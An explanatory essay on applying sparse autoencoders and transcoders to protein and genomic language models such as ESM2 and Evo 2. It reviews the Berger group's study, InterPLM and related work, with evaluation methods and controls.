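# What Bonnie Berger's protein work suggests about interpretability beyond text models

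## Sparse autoencoders and the Berger group's protein study

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one to break that activity into parts that a person can name. The method comes from the study of text models such as those behind ChatGPT. Since late 2024, several groups have applied it to protein language models, which predict amino acids instead of words, and others have done similar work on models of DNA and single cells. Proteins are convenient for testing the method because biologists have spent decades labeling them. If a researcher suspects that part of a network responds to a certain enzyme, they can check this against a database.

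One of these studies comes from the group of Bonnie Berger, a mathematician and computer scientist at MIT. In *Sparse autoencoders uncover biologically interpretable features in protein language model representations*, Gujral, Bafna and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on ESM2, a widely used family of protein language models, and found that many of the resulting features correspond to known protein families and functions.

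### Protein language models

A protein is a chain of amino acids. Each of the twenty common amino acids has its own letter, so biologists can write a protein as a string of text. Researchers train a protein language model by hiding some of the letters and adjusting the network until it predicts them well from the rest. *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations* (2026) explains that ESM2, a family of these models, was trained with about 15% of the residues hidden (a residue is one amino acid at one position). The training data held roughly 65 million sequences, and the largest ESM2 model has 15 billion parameters, according to *The Historical Evolution and Significance of Multiple Sequence Alignment*.

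A protein language model learns something about a protein's folded shape and its function in the cell, although it is trained without labels for either. Two residues that touch in the folded protein tend to change together over evolution, so a model can predict one better by using the other. *InterPLM* (Simon and Zou, 2024) cites evidence that protein language models mostly learn such coevolutionary patterns rather than the physics of folding.

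Each layer of the network produces a list of numbers for every residue, one number per neuron, which is the model's internal representation of that residue in its context. The smallest ESM2 model has six layers of 320 neurons each, and the largest has 48 layers of 5,120. A protein of 300 residues yields 300 lists at every layer. Researchers who need a single list for the whole protein commonly average over its residues, as *Protein Language Models Expose Viral Immune Mimicry* did with ESM2. Averaging suits properties of the whole protein but dilutes local ones. For example, an active site of five residues makes up less than 2% of a 300-residue average.

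MIT News' *Researchers glimpse the inner workings of protein language models* credits Berger and her former student Tristan Bepler with the first protein language model, in 2018. In 2021, she and her colleagues used such a model to find possible vaccine targets for influenza, HIV and SARS-CoV-2. They looked for sections of the viruses' surface proteins that are unlikely to mutate in ways that help the virus evade the immune system. The predictions came without explanations, and Berger said "we had absolutely no idea what was happening" in the model's components.

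Researchers had other ways to look inside protein models before SAEs. Some studied attention, the mechanism by which these networks pass information between positions, and found that its patterns reveal which residues touch. Others trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, on the model's activations using labeled data, to predict properties such as whether a residue is in a helix. A probe can find only properties the researcher already has labels for, and it doesn't show how the model itself divides up its information.

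### Superposition and the sparse autoencoder

Reading neurons one at a time mostly works poorly because a typical neuron responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network stores more concepts than it has neurons, so each concept is a pattern across many neurons and each neuron takes part in many concepts. Onkar Gujral, the graduate student who led the MIT study, calls this "entangled information".

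A toy case shows how it can work. Take a network with two neurons and three concepts, and let the concepts be three arrows in the plane, 120 degrees apart:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

The first neuron takes a non-zero value for all three concepts and the second for two of them, so neither neuron corresponds to a single concept. But when only one concept is present, the pair of values identifies it. The scheme depends on concepts rarely occurring together. If all three did, the arrows would cancel and the values would be (0, 0). Superposition is plausible in biology because many biological concepts rarely coincide. For example, hardly any protein is both a smell receptor and a kinase.

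An SAE tries to recover the arrows from the activations alone. It is a form of dictionary learning, a technique that *PairSAE* (2026) traces back to the 1990s, well before its use on language models. In Simon and Zou's notation, the SAE approximates an activation x as

x ≈ b + Σ fᵢ(x)dᵢ

Here b is a constant offset, each dᵢ is a direction in the space of neuron activations, and fᵢ(x) is how strongly that direction is present in x. The full list of directions is called the dictionary, and a direction together with its strength is called a feature. The network's encoder computes the strengths by subtracting an offset from x, multiplying the result by a matrix of weights, adding another offset and setting negative values to zero. Its decoder then multiplies each direction by its strength and adds up the results.

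Many dictionaries could reproduce x, so the training has to favour the sparse ones. The common objective has two terms:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ(x)

where x̂ is the reconstruction. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second charges for the total strength of the features in use, and the researcher sets the price λ. *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* applies this objective to a protein model, with the architecture of Simon and Zou.

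In the toy case, suppose that only the second concept is present, so that x = d₂. Because the three arrows sum to zero, the strengths (t, 1 + t, t) give zero reconstruction error for any t ≥ 0. Their total strength is 1 + 3t, so the second term is lowest at t = 0, where only the second concept has nonzero strength.

Some researchers drop the penalty and fix the number of active features directly. The encoder keeps the k largest strengths and sets the others to zero. *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026) describes an SAE of this kind for ESMC, a protein model with 6 billion parameters. The SAE expands 2,560 neurons into 16,384 features, of which exactly 64 are active for each residue.

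MIT News gives the example of a protein represented by 480 neurons, with an SAE spreading the same information over about 20,000 nodes, a roughly fortyfold increase. The figure of 480 is realistic, since one of the smaller ESM2 models, used by the site predictor *BiGKbhb*, produces 480 numbers per residue. Having many features available but few active at once lets a single feature represent a property of the protein. The extra nodes alone would achieve little. The training objective has no term for meaning, and Gujral stresses that "you aren't training it to be interpretable". Readable features are a by-product of sparsity.

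*Generative Latent Priors for Interpreting and Steering Protein Language Models* (Hinjos and Urcelay, 2026) lists several known defects of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) that carry over to protein studies. The reconstruction error has structure, so the dictionary misses some of the model's information. One concept can split into several features, and a general feature can fail to activate where a more specific one activates instead. Two SAEs trained from different random seeds can learn different dictionaries. The size of the dictionary also determines how fine-grained the features are, so 20,000 is a size the researcher chose, not a count of the concepts in the model.

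### Transcoders

An SAE describes the state of a network at one point. A transcoder, the variant that the MIT group also used, describes a step of computation. In the usual design it covers a layer's feed-forward block, the part that processes each position separately after attention has brought in information from elsewhere. The transcoder receives the block's input x and learns to predict the block's output. Its objective, as *Transcoder-based Circuit Analysis for Interpretable Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2025) gives it, keeps the sparsity penalty and changes only the target:

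‖x̂ − MLP(x)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

MLP(x) is what the block really computes, x̂ is the transcoder's prediction of it, and z is the list of feature strengths.

The change of target matters for tracing information through the network. Each transcoder feature has an encoder direction, which determines what activates it, and a decoder direction, which it adds to the output. The dot product of an early feature's decoder direction and a later feature's encoder direction measures how strongly the first feature affects the second. *DifFRACT* (2026) points out that this number is the same for every input on a path that runs only through feed-forward blocks. Paths through attention are more complicated because attention's routing changes from one input to the next. Later work has used transcoders to trace such chains of features in biological models.

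In *Researchers Decode How Protein Language Models Think, Making AI More Transparent*, an article in *The Scientist*, Lius quotes Berger's reason for including transcoders, which is that a transcoder "might give you the model's logic of thinking". The "might" is needed because a transcoder imitates a block's output, and a good imitation could in principle compute that output differently. The group's stated result for its transcoders is also more modest, since it concerns how readable their features are rather than how the model reasons.

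### What Gujral and colleagues did and found

The paper appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* on 26 August 2025. Its four authors are Gujral, a doctoral student in mathematics; Mihir Bafna, a graduate student in computer science; Eric Alm, a professor of biological engineering; and Berger, the senior author. They examined ESM2's representations of whole proteins and of single residues. A protein-level feature is active to some degree on the whole molecule and can represent a protein family or a function in the cell. A residue-level feature is active at particular positions, so it can also mark a site or a short motif.

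For the protein-level SAEs, the group tested whether features were associated with terms from the Gene Ontology (GO), a vocabulary biologists use to record what a gene or protein does, which processes it belongs to and where in the cell it works. Such tests generally take the proteins on which a feature is most active and check whether a term appears among them more often than expected by chance. If 1% of all proteins in a collection carry a term, 100 proteins picked at random should include about one carrier. If the 100 proteins on which a feature is most active include 60 carriers, the feature and the term are clearly related. With thousands of features and thousands of terms, some matches will arise by luck, so the threshold has to be strict.

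Gujral and colleagues found that many features are tightly associated with GO terms at all levels of the hierarchy. GO runs from broad terms such as catalytic activity down to single reactions, so the result suggests that ESM2's representations contain both coarse and fine distinctions. However, the levels are not independent, because a protein with a specific term also has every broader term above it. A feature for one narrow class of enzymes will therefore show some association with the broader terms too.

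The second test used Claude, Anthropic's language model, to write a plain-English description of each protein-level and residue-level feature. MIT News reports that the researchers asked Claude to compare the sparse representations with what is known about each protein, such as its molecular function, its family or its location in the cell. One description identified a feature as a detector of proteins that carry ions or amino acids across membranes, especially the cell's outer membrane. Because Claude was given the biological records, its descriptions summarise the match between features and labels at scale but add little independent evidence that the match is real. An outside biophysicist, James Fraser of the University of California, San Francisco, has doubts about using one AI to interpret another at all.

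The features that the group singles out are quite specific:

- the NAD kinase family, enzymes that attach a phosphate group to the coenzyme NAD;
- the IUNH family, which splits nucleosides, the building blocks of RNA and DNA without their phosphate;
- the PTH family, which frees transfer RNA from unfinished protein chains;
- methyltransferase activity, the attachment of methyl groups to other molecules;
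- the perception of smell and taste.

The properties that features most often encoded included protein family and certain functions, among them several metabolic and biosynthetic processes, according to MIT News. One would expect this from a model that has processed only sequences, because members of a family descend from a common ancestor and still have similar sequences. They usually share a function too, so a feature that is active on all NAD kinases may reflect either the reaction these enzymes carry out or just their family resemblance. A match with the family's label is equally consistent with both. In the sensory case, the label names a process in the animal, but smell receptors form large families of their own, so ancestry could explain much of the match there too.

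The SAE found its features in ESM2's activations without any labels, and researchers used biology only afterwards, to name them. Protein families and functions emerged among these features, which means they correspond to directions along which the activations are sparse. A linear probe could have shown that information about NAD kinases is present somewhere in the network, but not that an unsupervised method would pick them out as a unit.

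The group also compared features with the original neurons and found the features more interpretable in every SAE and transcoder it trained. This consistency makes it unlikely that the advantage depends on one fortunate choice of settings. The result also fits the superposition account, on which single neurons should be hard to interpret and the right directions easier. But this is indirect evidence for that account, because a large sparse dictionary might be easier to label than a few hundred dense neurons for other reasons. For instance, narrow features might happen to match narrow labels better.

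### Was it the first?

Four earlier papers had applied SAEs to protein language models, although MIT News called the Berger group's study the first to do so. Elana Simon and James Zou at Stanford posted *InterPLM*, which applied SAEs to every layer of the smallest ESM2 model, as a preprint in November 2024. Villegas Garcia and Ansuini followed in February 2025 with *Interpreting and Steering Protein Language Models through Sparse Autoencoders*. That same month, Adams, Bai and colleagues reported SAEs on ESM2 in *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*. In March, Parsan and colleagues' *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* extended the method to the 3-billion-parameter ESM2 model that the structure predictor ESMFold is built on. It cites Simon and Zou and Adams and colleagues as prior work.

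Fraser more accurately told Lius that the MIT paper is "among the first in a group of similar papers" that came out around the same time. Journal publication is slow, and several groups evidently had the same idea once SAEs began producing results on text models.

Simon and Zou had worked with residues and left open what protein-level representations contain. In November 2026, Hinjos and Urcelay described the MIT study as later work that extended *InterPLM*'s approach to that level and to GO. The study also added transcoders. It was not the first to find readable features in ESM2. Several groups found them using different dictionaries and different labels, which is better evidence that the method carries over from text than one group could have supplied.

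### What Berger and Gujral want from the method

Berger's main concern is trust. She says the success of AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's structure from an alignment of many related sequences, led people to trust protein language models too, although these work from one sequence and can be less accurate. Users have since noticed the errors, and now "people either put zero trust or all their trust" in the models, she told Lius. Knowing what a model picks up on should help users tell good predictions from bad ones. The study takes a first step by identifying readable features that ESM2 represents, but someone would still have to show that predictions based on certain features fail more often than others.

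In the nearer term, interpretability can help researchers choose a model that represents the property their task depends on, or adjust the input to get better results. Berger also hopes to apply SAEs and transcoders to two models her group built earlier, one for optimising therapeutic antibodies and one for predicting which drugs interact with which protein targets.

The most ambitious aim is to discover new biology by examining the models' internals. Gujral said this could happen "at some point when the models get a lot more powerful". The named features in the paper have names because biologists had already described the corresponding protein families and functions.

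Gujral and colleagues limit their conclusions to protein language models and their applications, including their claim that the work "opens the door to safety, trust, and explainability". Other researchers have drawn wider conclusions about interpreting AI systems. Simon and Zou, for instance, note that judgements of whether an SAE feature is interpretable tend to be subjective in every domain. Earlier researchers turned to chess and Othello, where the position on the board provides an objective label for a feature to match. Simon and Zou suggest that the structural and functional annotations of proteins could serve the same purpose, although it takes a biologist to read them.

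## Evidence from matching features to biological labels

Simon and Zou turned that suggestion into a score. They drew 50,000 proteins from Swiss-Prot, an expert-curated database, and converged its annotations into yes-or-no labels for every residue. The 433 concepts include active sites, disulfide bonds, zinc fingers, signal peptides and many kinds of domain (a stretch of protein that folds and works as a unit). They rescaled each feature so that its highest activation was 1, and counted it as "on" wherever it exceeded a threshold. A feature matches a concept if it is on where the label is present and off elsewhere.

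### Scoring a feature that is narrower than its label

Precision is the share of the feature's active residues that carry the label, and recall is the share of labeled residues on which the feature is active. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

This works badly when a feature is much narrower than the label. Simon and Zou give the example of a feature that activates on two conserved positions in tyrosine recombinases, enzymes that cut and rejoin DNA. In their test set, it activates in all 45 of these proteins and nowhere else, so its precision is 1. But it activates on only two residues of each labeled domain, which is hundreds of residues long, so its recall is 0.011. Its F1 is about 0.02, even though it identifies the family without error.

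The solution is to keep measuring precision per residue but measure recall per domain, counting a domain as found if the feature is active anywhere inside it. The recombinase feature finds all 45 domains, so its recall is 1.0, and its F1 is also 1.0.

The adjusted score lets narrow features match broad labels, and a high score is hard to reach by chance. If a feature activates at random and a label covers a share p of all residues, the feature's precision will be about p, and its recall can approach 1 if the domains are long. F1 is then at most 2p/(1 + p), which exceeds 0.5 only when p is above one third. In a varied sample of proteins, a single type of domain covers far less than a third of the residues.

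The score doesn't measure how much of a domain a feature covers. A feature for two residues and a feature for the entire recombinase domain can both score 1.0, though they represent different things. The threshold for a match is also fairly low, at 0.5. A feature that activates on one residue in half of the domains, and never outside them, scores 0.67 and counts as a match.

Simon and Zou tried five thresholds per feature and kept the best. To guard against lucky choices, they counted a match only if it passed separately in each half of the proteins. They describe no step in their methods to keep closely related proteins from being split across the halves, so a feature tied to a few nearly identical sequences could pass in both.

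### Features against neurons

SAE features did much better than neurons on this test. The size of the advantage depends on what one counts, because the SAE has far more features than the layer has neurons. The preprint gives the dictionary size as both 10,420 and 10,240. The second figure must be correct, since the SAE expands 320 neurons by a factor of 32.

| InterPLM, best layer | SAE features | Neurons |
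|---|---|---|
| Units in the layer | 10,240 | 320 |
| Matches with F1 above 0.5 | 2,548 | 46 |
| Matches as a share of units | 25% | 14% |
| Distinct concepts matched | 143 | 15 |

The ratio is 55 to 1 in number of matches but less than 2 to 1 in shares. Even the 25% is probably too high, because the count described in the methods section is of feature–concept pairs, so a feature that matches two concepts would count twice. Elsewhere the preprint puts the share of features with any Swiss-Prot label below 20%, or fewer than 2,048 features.

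The number of concepts matched is better evidence. The features matched a third of the 433 concepts and the neurons about 3%. SAEs trained on a copy of the model with shuffled weights matched no concepts, so dictionary size alone cannot explain the result, though a larger dictionary does offer more candidates for each concept. The neurons mostly matched large or common categories, such as protein kinases, ABC transporters and disordered regions (stretches without a fixed shape).

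The comparison does handicap neurons that signal a concept by going strongly negative. Simon and Zou scaled each neuron from its lowest value to its highest and treated only high values as "on", so these neurons could not match the concept.

Several features often share one label. Three neighbouring features in the dictionary all match the beta barrel of TonB-dependent receptors, a barrel-shaped channel in the outer membrane of bacteria. One is specific to these receptors and scores 0.998. The other two also activate on other beta barrels, so the label is too narrow for them. Their lower precision reduces their scores to 0.793 and 0.611, but they still count as matches.

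These numbers come from the smallest ESM2 model, which has 8 million parameters. In *Scaling Sparse Autoencoders to Interpret Protein Structure Prediction*, Yang, Yang and Parsan found that SAEs on the 3-billion-parameter version capture significantly more biological concepts than SAEs on smaller models.

### Family features and probes

Adams and colleagues trained SAEs on the 650-million-parameter ESM2 model and tested the features against whole protein families. For each feature, they found the protein on which it was most active, looked up that protein's family in the InterPro database, and measured how well the feature separated members from non-members among held-out proteins. They counted a feature as family-specific if its F1 score was above 0.7. Before the test, they grouped Swiss-Prot sequences at 30% identity, so a feature had to activate on distant relatives to score well.

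A large subset of features behaved this way. One activates strongly on the central helix of beta-lactamases, the enzymes that make bacteria resistant to penicillin, and barely on similar helices in other proteins. Other features are generic. One activates on disordered regions in many families, and several activate on helices only under particular conditions, such as at the start of a helix or when the helix is buried inside the protein.

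The balance between the two kinds of feature depends partly on the SAE. Allowing fewer active features per residue produced more family-specific features, and so did enlarging the dictionary. Family-specific features were most common in ESM2's early-to-middle layers. A statement such as "ESM2 mostly represents families" would therefore need to include the SAE's settings.

The result fits the family features that Gujral and colleagues found, such as the one for NAD kinases. But the F1 test is stricter than a test for association with GO terms, because a feature can be associated with a term and still miss most of the proteins that carry it. In the earlier example, 60 of a feature's 100 top proteins carried a term, which is a clear association. If the feature is active only on those 100 proteins and 600 proteins carry the term in all, it misses 540 of them. Its precision is then 0.6, its recall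 0.1 and its F1 0.17.

Adams and colleagues also lean towards ancestry as the explanation. They compare the family features to groupings by sequence homology, or descent from a common ancestor. Their test cannot separate ancestry from function any better than the GO terms could.

Their other approach was to start from a property and find features that predict it. They trained linear probes on the SAE features and inspected the features with the largest weights. The probes performed about as well as probes on ESM2's activations, and better on secondary structure (whether a residue sits in a helix, a strand or neither). For location in the cell, the top features included some that activate on known targeting signals. One activates on a nuclear localization signal made of two clusters of lysine and arginine, with a linker of varying length between them. Others activate on signal peptides, which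 direct a protein out of the cell.

The thermostability probe was less impressive biologically but perhaps more useful. In the middle layers, its strongest features each detected a single amino acid, such as arginine or glutamine. ESM2's predictions of heat resistance seem to depend largely on amino acid composition, which would explain why larger models do no better at the task. Probes on early layers also relied on shortcuts. In layer 4, the top feature for helices activates on proline, which often sits at the ends of helices, and the top feature for disorder activates on the start of the chain, which is often disordered. Readable features made these weaknesses visible, which is close to what Berger wants from the method.

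### Starting from the concept in Evo 2

Evo 2, from the Arc Institute and its partners, is a genomic language model trained to predict the next letter of DNA. *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* describes an SAE that Brixi, Durrant and colleagues trained with the interpretability company Goodfire on the 7-billion-parameter version of the model. The SAE expands the 4,096 neurons of layer 26 into 32,768 features.

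The SAE is a BatchTopK SAE, which pools the activations from a batch of B positions and keeps the kB strongest, rather than keeping the k strongest at each position. Here k is 64, so positions use 64 features on average, but a complicated stretch of DNA can use more and a simple one fewer. The choice of layer was informal. Goodfire's *Interpreting Evo 2* explains that layer 26 of 32 had the most interesting biological features on a first inspection.

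Labeling features one by one is harder for DNA than for text, because even an expert learns little from reading the letters that activate a feature. Brixi and colleagues therefore started with a concept that a DNA model ought to represent, averaged each feature's activation separately over sequence with and without the concept, and looked for the largest difference. They call this contrastive feature search. Subtracting the averages removes features that are active throughout the sample, such as one for bacterial DNA in general.

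For genes, they used a weighted version of the search. In humans, the coding parts of a gene lie in exons, and between the exons are introns, which the cell cuts out before it makes the protein. The score for a feature on an annotated stretch of DNA is

Σ fᵢ(4mᵢ − 3)

where fᵢ is the activation at base i, and mᵢ is 1 if the base carries the label and 0 if not. Activation inside the labeled region counts once, and activation outside it counts three times against the feature. The total is positive only if more than three quarters of the activation falls inside. The researchers then inspected the top candidates by eye and chose one each for coding sequence, introns, exon starts and exon ends.

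The coding feature also activates on bacterial genes, which suggests that it represents protein-coding DNA in general. The exon-start feature calls for more caution. The researchers searched for it using the first 50 bases of each exon as the label, but narrowed the label to the first 25 when computing the F1 score, "in consideration of the firing patterns of the feature". Fitting the label to the feature in this way inflates the score. The researchers also used these features to map the exons of a woolly mammoth gene. Evo 2's training data included the African elephant genome but no mammoth genome, so this shows generalization to a closely related species.

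Brixi and colleagues also labeled the coding DNA of the bacterium *E. coli* by the shape of the encoded protein, and found one feature whose activation correlates with helices and another with beta sheets. Evo 2 was trained only on DNA, so it must have learned sequence patterns associated with protein shape.

The most discussed feature concerns prophages, which are viral genomes inserted into bacterial DNA. The search compared annotated prophages with the surrounding sequence in 100 bacterial genomes. The feature it selected activates on known prophages in *E. coli* and also on CRISPR spacers, the fragments of viral DNA that bacteria keep as a record of past infections. When the researchers scrambled the spacers, the feature stayed active. They conclude that Evo 2 associates spacers with viruses and has not just memorised viral sequences. A simpler reading is that within a CRISPR array the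 feature depends on the surroundings, since scrambling left no viral sequence in the spacers. On that reading, "prophage" describes only part of what the feature represents. *LAMBDA*, a benchmark for prophage detection, later found that the feature's activation was clean in some genomes and noisy in others.

The preprint's abstract describes Evo 2 as learning biological features "autonomously". *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026), the version published in *Nature*, uses the milder phrase "representations associated with biological features". The milder phrase fits the evidence better because this kind of search measures association.

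Concept-first search is also limited because it will always find a best match among 32,768 features, even if that match is poor, and a few good examples don't show how often it fails. *Interpreting Genomic Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, measures this with a benchmark of human genome annotations. SAE features were more interpretable than Evo 2's raw embeddings in 42 of 55 concept evaluations (76%) and had no advantage in the other 13. In 26 of the 55, the features reached an F1 above 0.7. SAEs trained on several species and on longer stretches of DNA recovered human annotations better.

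### What the labels leave out

Most features in these dictionaries match no label, including more than 80% of InterPLM's. Many of the unmatched features probably represent known biology that the labels leave out, rather than undiscovered biology or noise. Simon and Zou's 433 concepts omit some of Swiss-Prot's own annotations, including membrane-spanning regions, DNA-binding regions and protein families, so a feature for any of these would count as unmatched. One group of three unmatched features activates on glycosyltransferases, a well-known class of enzymes that attach sugars. Another unmatched feature activates on a helix built from repeats of six residues, a shape that biologists know but Swiss-Prot does not annotate.

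Curation is also slow. *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model* notes that the main database of short functional motifs in eukaryotes held only about 350 entries as of 2025, because finding a motif takes laborious experiments.

Missing labels lower the scores of features that do match. Simon and Zou's feature for the Nudix box, a short enzyme motif, was highly active on a protein that had no such label in Swiss-Prot. InterPro, a separate database, does record a Nudix motif in that protein, so the apparent false positive was a gap in Swiss-Prot. Another feature suggested binding sites in bacterial glycosyltransferases that no database confirms, and these remain predictions until someone tests them. Features that match no label are even harder to interpret. Adams and colleagues found one that activates mainly on runs of alanine and helps predict whether a protein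 sits in the cell membrane. They could not say whether it reflects an unknown mechanism, a bias in the data or a flaw in the SAE.

Researchers can avoid some of these gaps by computing labels instead of collecting them. Brixi and colleagues got their helix and sheet labels from a program that assigns secondary structure from a protein's three-dimensional coordinates. Simon and Zou used geometry without any named concept. They took the residue where a feature was most active and compared the feature's average activation on residues within two positions along the chain with its average on residues within 6 ångströms in the folded protein. If the second average is high, the feature is active on residues that are close together in the folded protein, even if they are far apart in the sequence. Both tests used structures predicted by AlphaFold. *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features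 with Geometric Annotations* also uses geometric labels. Such labels can be computed for any protein with a known or predicted structure, but they don't describe what the protein does.

Brixi and colleagues made one set of labels themselves by introducing mutations into human genes. They found a feature that activates just after a frameshift, a mutation that garbles the rest of the gene by shifting how the cell groups the DNA letters. They knew exactly where each mutation was, so the labels did not depend on a curator finding it.

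### Descriptions written by language models

When no biological label matches a feature, someone has to describe it in words. *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* reports that this still depends heavily on manual analysis by experts. Because each layer has thousands of features, most groups would like to give this job to a language model, as Gujral and colleagues did with Claude. Fraser objects that this uses one poorly understood system to explain another. A fluent description may be wrong, and readers can't easily tell.

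The best reply is to test whether a description can be used to predict the feature's activation on other proteins, as Simon and Zou did for 1,200 features. For each feature, Claude 3.5 Sonnet received about 40 proteins with their Swiss-Prot records and the feature's activation on them, and wrote a description. It then received a second set of proteins without activations and used the description and the records to predict how active the feature would be on each. The median correlation between predicted and measured activations was 0.72, where 1 would be perfect. This meets the core of Fraser's objection because the descriptions were scored against ESM2's measured activations rather than by Claude's judgement.

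The test is easier than it sounds. The records given to Claude included each protein's name, family and functions, so a description that merely named the right family could predict well. Claude also predicted only the highest activation anywhere in the protein, so the result doesn't show whether the description identifies the right residues. A correlation of 0.72 accounts for only about half of the variation. The feature for the six-residue helix did worse than the other examples that Simon and Zou discuss, perhaps because that shape occurs in proteins with unrelated functions, so family names don't help predict it.

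A weak description does not prove that a feature is meaningless, since the describer may have failed. Among the features tested, the accuracy of the description barely correlated with how well the feature matched a Swiss-Prot concept (a correlation of 0.11). The specific beta-barrel feature matched its concept with an F1 of 0.998, but its description scored only 0.73. Interpretability and description quality therefore need separate measurements. This matters more as automated descriptions spread. GPT-5 has described all 16,384 features of the SAE for ESMC, and each description is a hypothesis that a prediction test like Simon and Zou's could check.

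## Evidence from controls, independent tests and interventions

A feature can match a biological label because of the data rather than anything the model learned, in which case an untrained network would show the match too. The match may also hold only in the proteins or genomes that the researchers examined. Even a genuine match doesn't show that the model uses the feature, because activations can contain information that doesn't affect the model's predictions. Researchers test these possibilities by running the method on networks with random weights, checking features on new data, and changing a feature to see how the output changes.

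### Networks with random weights

As a control, Simon and Zou shuffled the numbers within each weight matrix of the smallest ESM2 model. This kept the architecture and the spread of weights but removed what the model had learned in training. SAEs trained on the shuffled model found no features for Swiss-Prot concepts, but did find hundreds of features that were each strongly associated with a single type of amino acid. Each amino acid enters the network as its own fixed list of numbers, and even random layers preserve some of the differences between these lists. An SAE can therefore find a "cysteine" feature in a network that has learned nothing about proteins.

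The control was slightly unfair, since Simon and Zou tried 20 SAEs per layer on the real model and only six on the shuffled one. But that can hardly explain a difference between thousands of matches and none.

A similar experiment on text models seems to contradict this. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, replaced the weights of Pythia text models with random numbers of the same mean and variance. They trained SAEs on the randomized models and had a Llama model write a description of 100 features from each SAE. The Llama model then used each description to judge whether the right words had been marked in a set of passages. In many settings, features from random networks scored about as well as features from trained ones. Scores fell to near chance when the researchers gave every word a new random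 vector each time it occurred, so the test can give low scores.

The two results disagree mainly because the tests reward different things. A feature that is active on a single word is very easy to describe, so it does well on Heap and colleagues' test. They checked for such features by measuring how widely each feature's activation spreads over different words:

H = −Σ pₜ log pₜ

Here pₜ is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on word t, and H is zero if all of it falls on one word. H tended to be lower in the random networks, and it did not rise in later layers as it did in the trained ones. The random text models thus produced the counterpart of Simon and Zou's amino acid features.

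Swiss-Prot concepts usually depend on context, so matching features against them filters such features out. Suppose a feature is active on every cysteine and one cysteine in five carries the disulfide bond label. The feature's recall is 1.0 but its precision is 0.2, so its F1 is 0.33, below the threshold for a match. In text, a one-word feature is easier to mistake for a concept than a cysteine detector is in proteins, because many single words have a clear meaning. Earlier work on chess, which Heap and colleagues cite, fits this explanation. The researchers there also had labels that depend on context, and SAEs found considerably more meaningful structure in trained chess models than in random ones.

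Labels that depend on context therefore matter, and they are the best argument for using proteins as a testing ground. The automated descriptions of protein features lack this safeguard. Someone could test them by having Claude describe the features of a shuffled ESM2 and comparing the scores with those for the trained model. Repeating the control on larger ESM2 models would also help, because Heap and colleagues found that the gap between trained and random networks narrowed as Pythia models grew.

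Another control is to randomise the SAE and leave the model intact. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) did this on text models by fixing parts of the SAE at their random starting values, or by letting the dictionary's directions move only slightly from them. These SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones, and 0.73 against 0.72 on a test of editing the model's facts. If a mostly random dictionary on ESM2 also matched many Swiss-Prot concepts, the matches would still reflect what ESM2 had learned, but they would be weak evidence that the SAE had found the model's own units.

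### Simulations with known answers

Nobody knows the true list of concepts in ESM2, so nobody can check an SAE's dictionary against it. A simulation makes this check possible because the researcher chooses the concepts. In *Can sparse autoencoders make sense of gene expression latent variable models?*, Schuster (2024) simulated gene activity in cells, starting with hidden variables that represented the cell's core programs. Batch effects and cell type modified these variables, which then determined the observed gene counts. Schuster trained an ordinary autoencoder to compress the counts, then trained SAEs on the compressed representation.

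The SAEs recovered the observed counts almost perfectly, along with the hidden variables directly upstream of them, but no individual feature represented the original core programs. Part of this loss occurred before the SAE was applied, because the compressed representation retained the original variables least well. An SAE can only separate information that the model has retained, and training a model to reproduce its data most strongly favors retaining information close to that data, while biologists often want to find the deeper causes.

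Schuster also found that SAEs did not identify the known variables significantly better than three older methods for finding directions in data (PCA, ICA and SVD). The case for SAEs rests more on finding features that nobody specified in advance, and on giving researchers features to steer.

Korznikov and colleagues ran a simulation closer to the theory of superposition. They packed 3,200 random directions into 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and gave each SAE the right dictionary size and sparsity. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real data, all four SAE designs accounted for about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, nearly all of them common ones. Those three included BatchTopK, which Brixi and colleagues used for Evo 2. The fourth design, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of features at every position,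 recovered 43%.

The simulated directions were random and unrelated, unlike biological concepts, so these percentages don't transfer to Evo 2. But they show that good reconstruction is weak evidence that the dictionary is right. They also give a reason to expect SAEs to miss rare concepts, which are the ones biologists are least likely to know already.

### Evo 2's prophage feature on new genomes

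Brixi and colleagues chose Evo 2's prophage feature, f/19746, using 100 bacterial genomes. *LAMBDA* tests it on a benchmark of 80 bacterial genomes containing 386 verified prophages. It scores the feature by the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which accounts for true and false positives and true and false negatives.

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

A perfect detector has an MCC of 1, and random guessing has an MCC of 0. MCC suits this task because prophages make up a small part of a genome. If a genome is cut into 1,000 pieces and 30 of them come from prophages, a detector that never reports a prophage is right about 97% of the pieces but useless. A detector that finds 20 of the 30 and raises 10 false alarms is right about 98% of the pieces and has an MCC of 0.66.

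The prophage feature averaged 0.636, close to this second detector. A neural network classifier trained on Evo 2's activations averaged 0.680, and geNomad, the best conventional tool in the comparison, scored about 0.11 higher than the classifier. For a single feature from an SAE trained without labels, 0.636 is a good result, and it shows that the match was not peculiar to the genomes used to find it. However, scores varied a lot between genomes, and in the worse ones the feature had a noisy background or was active in the wrong places.

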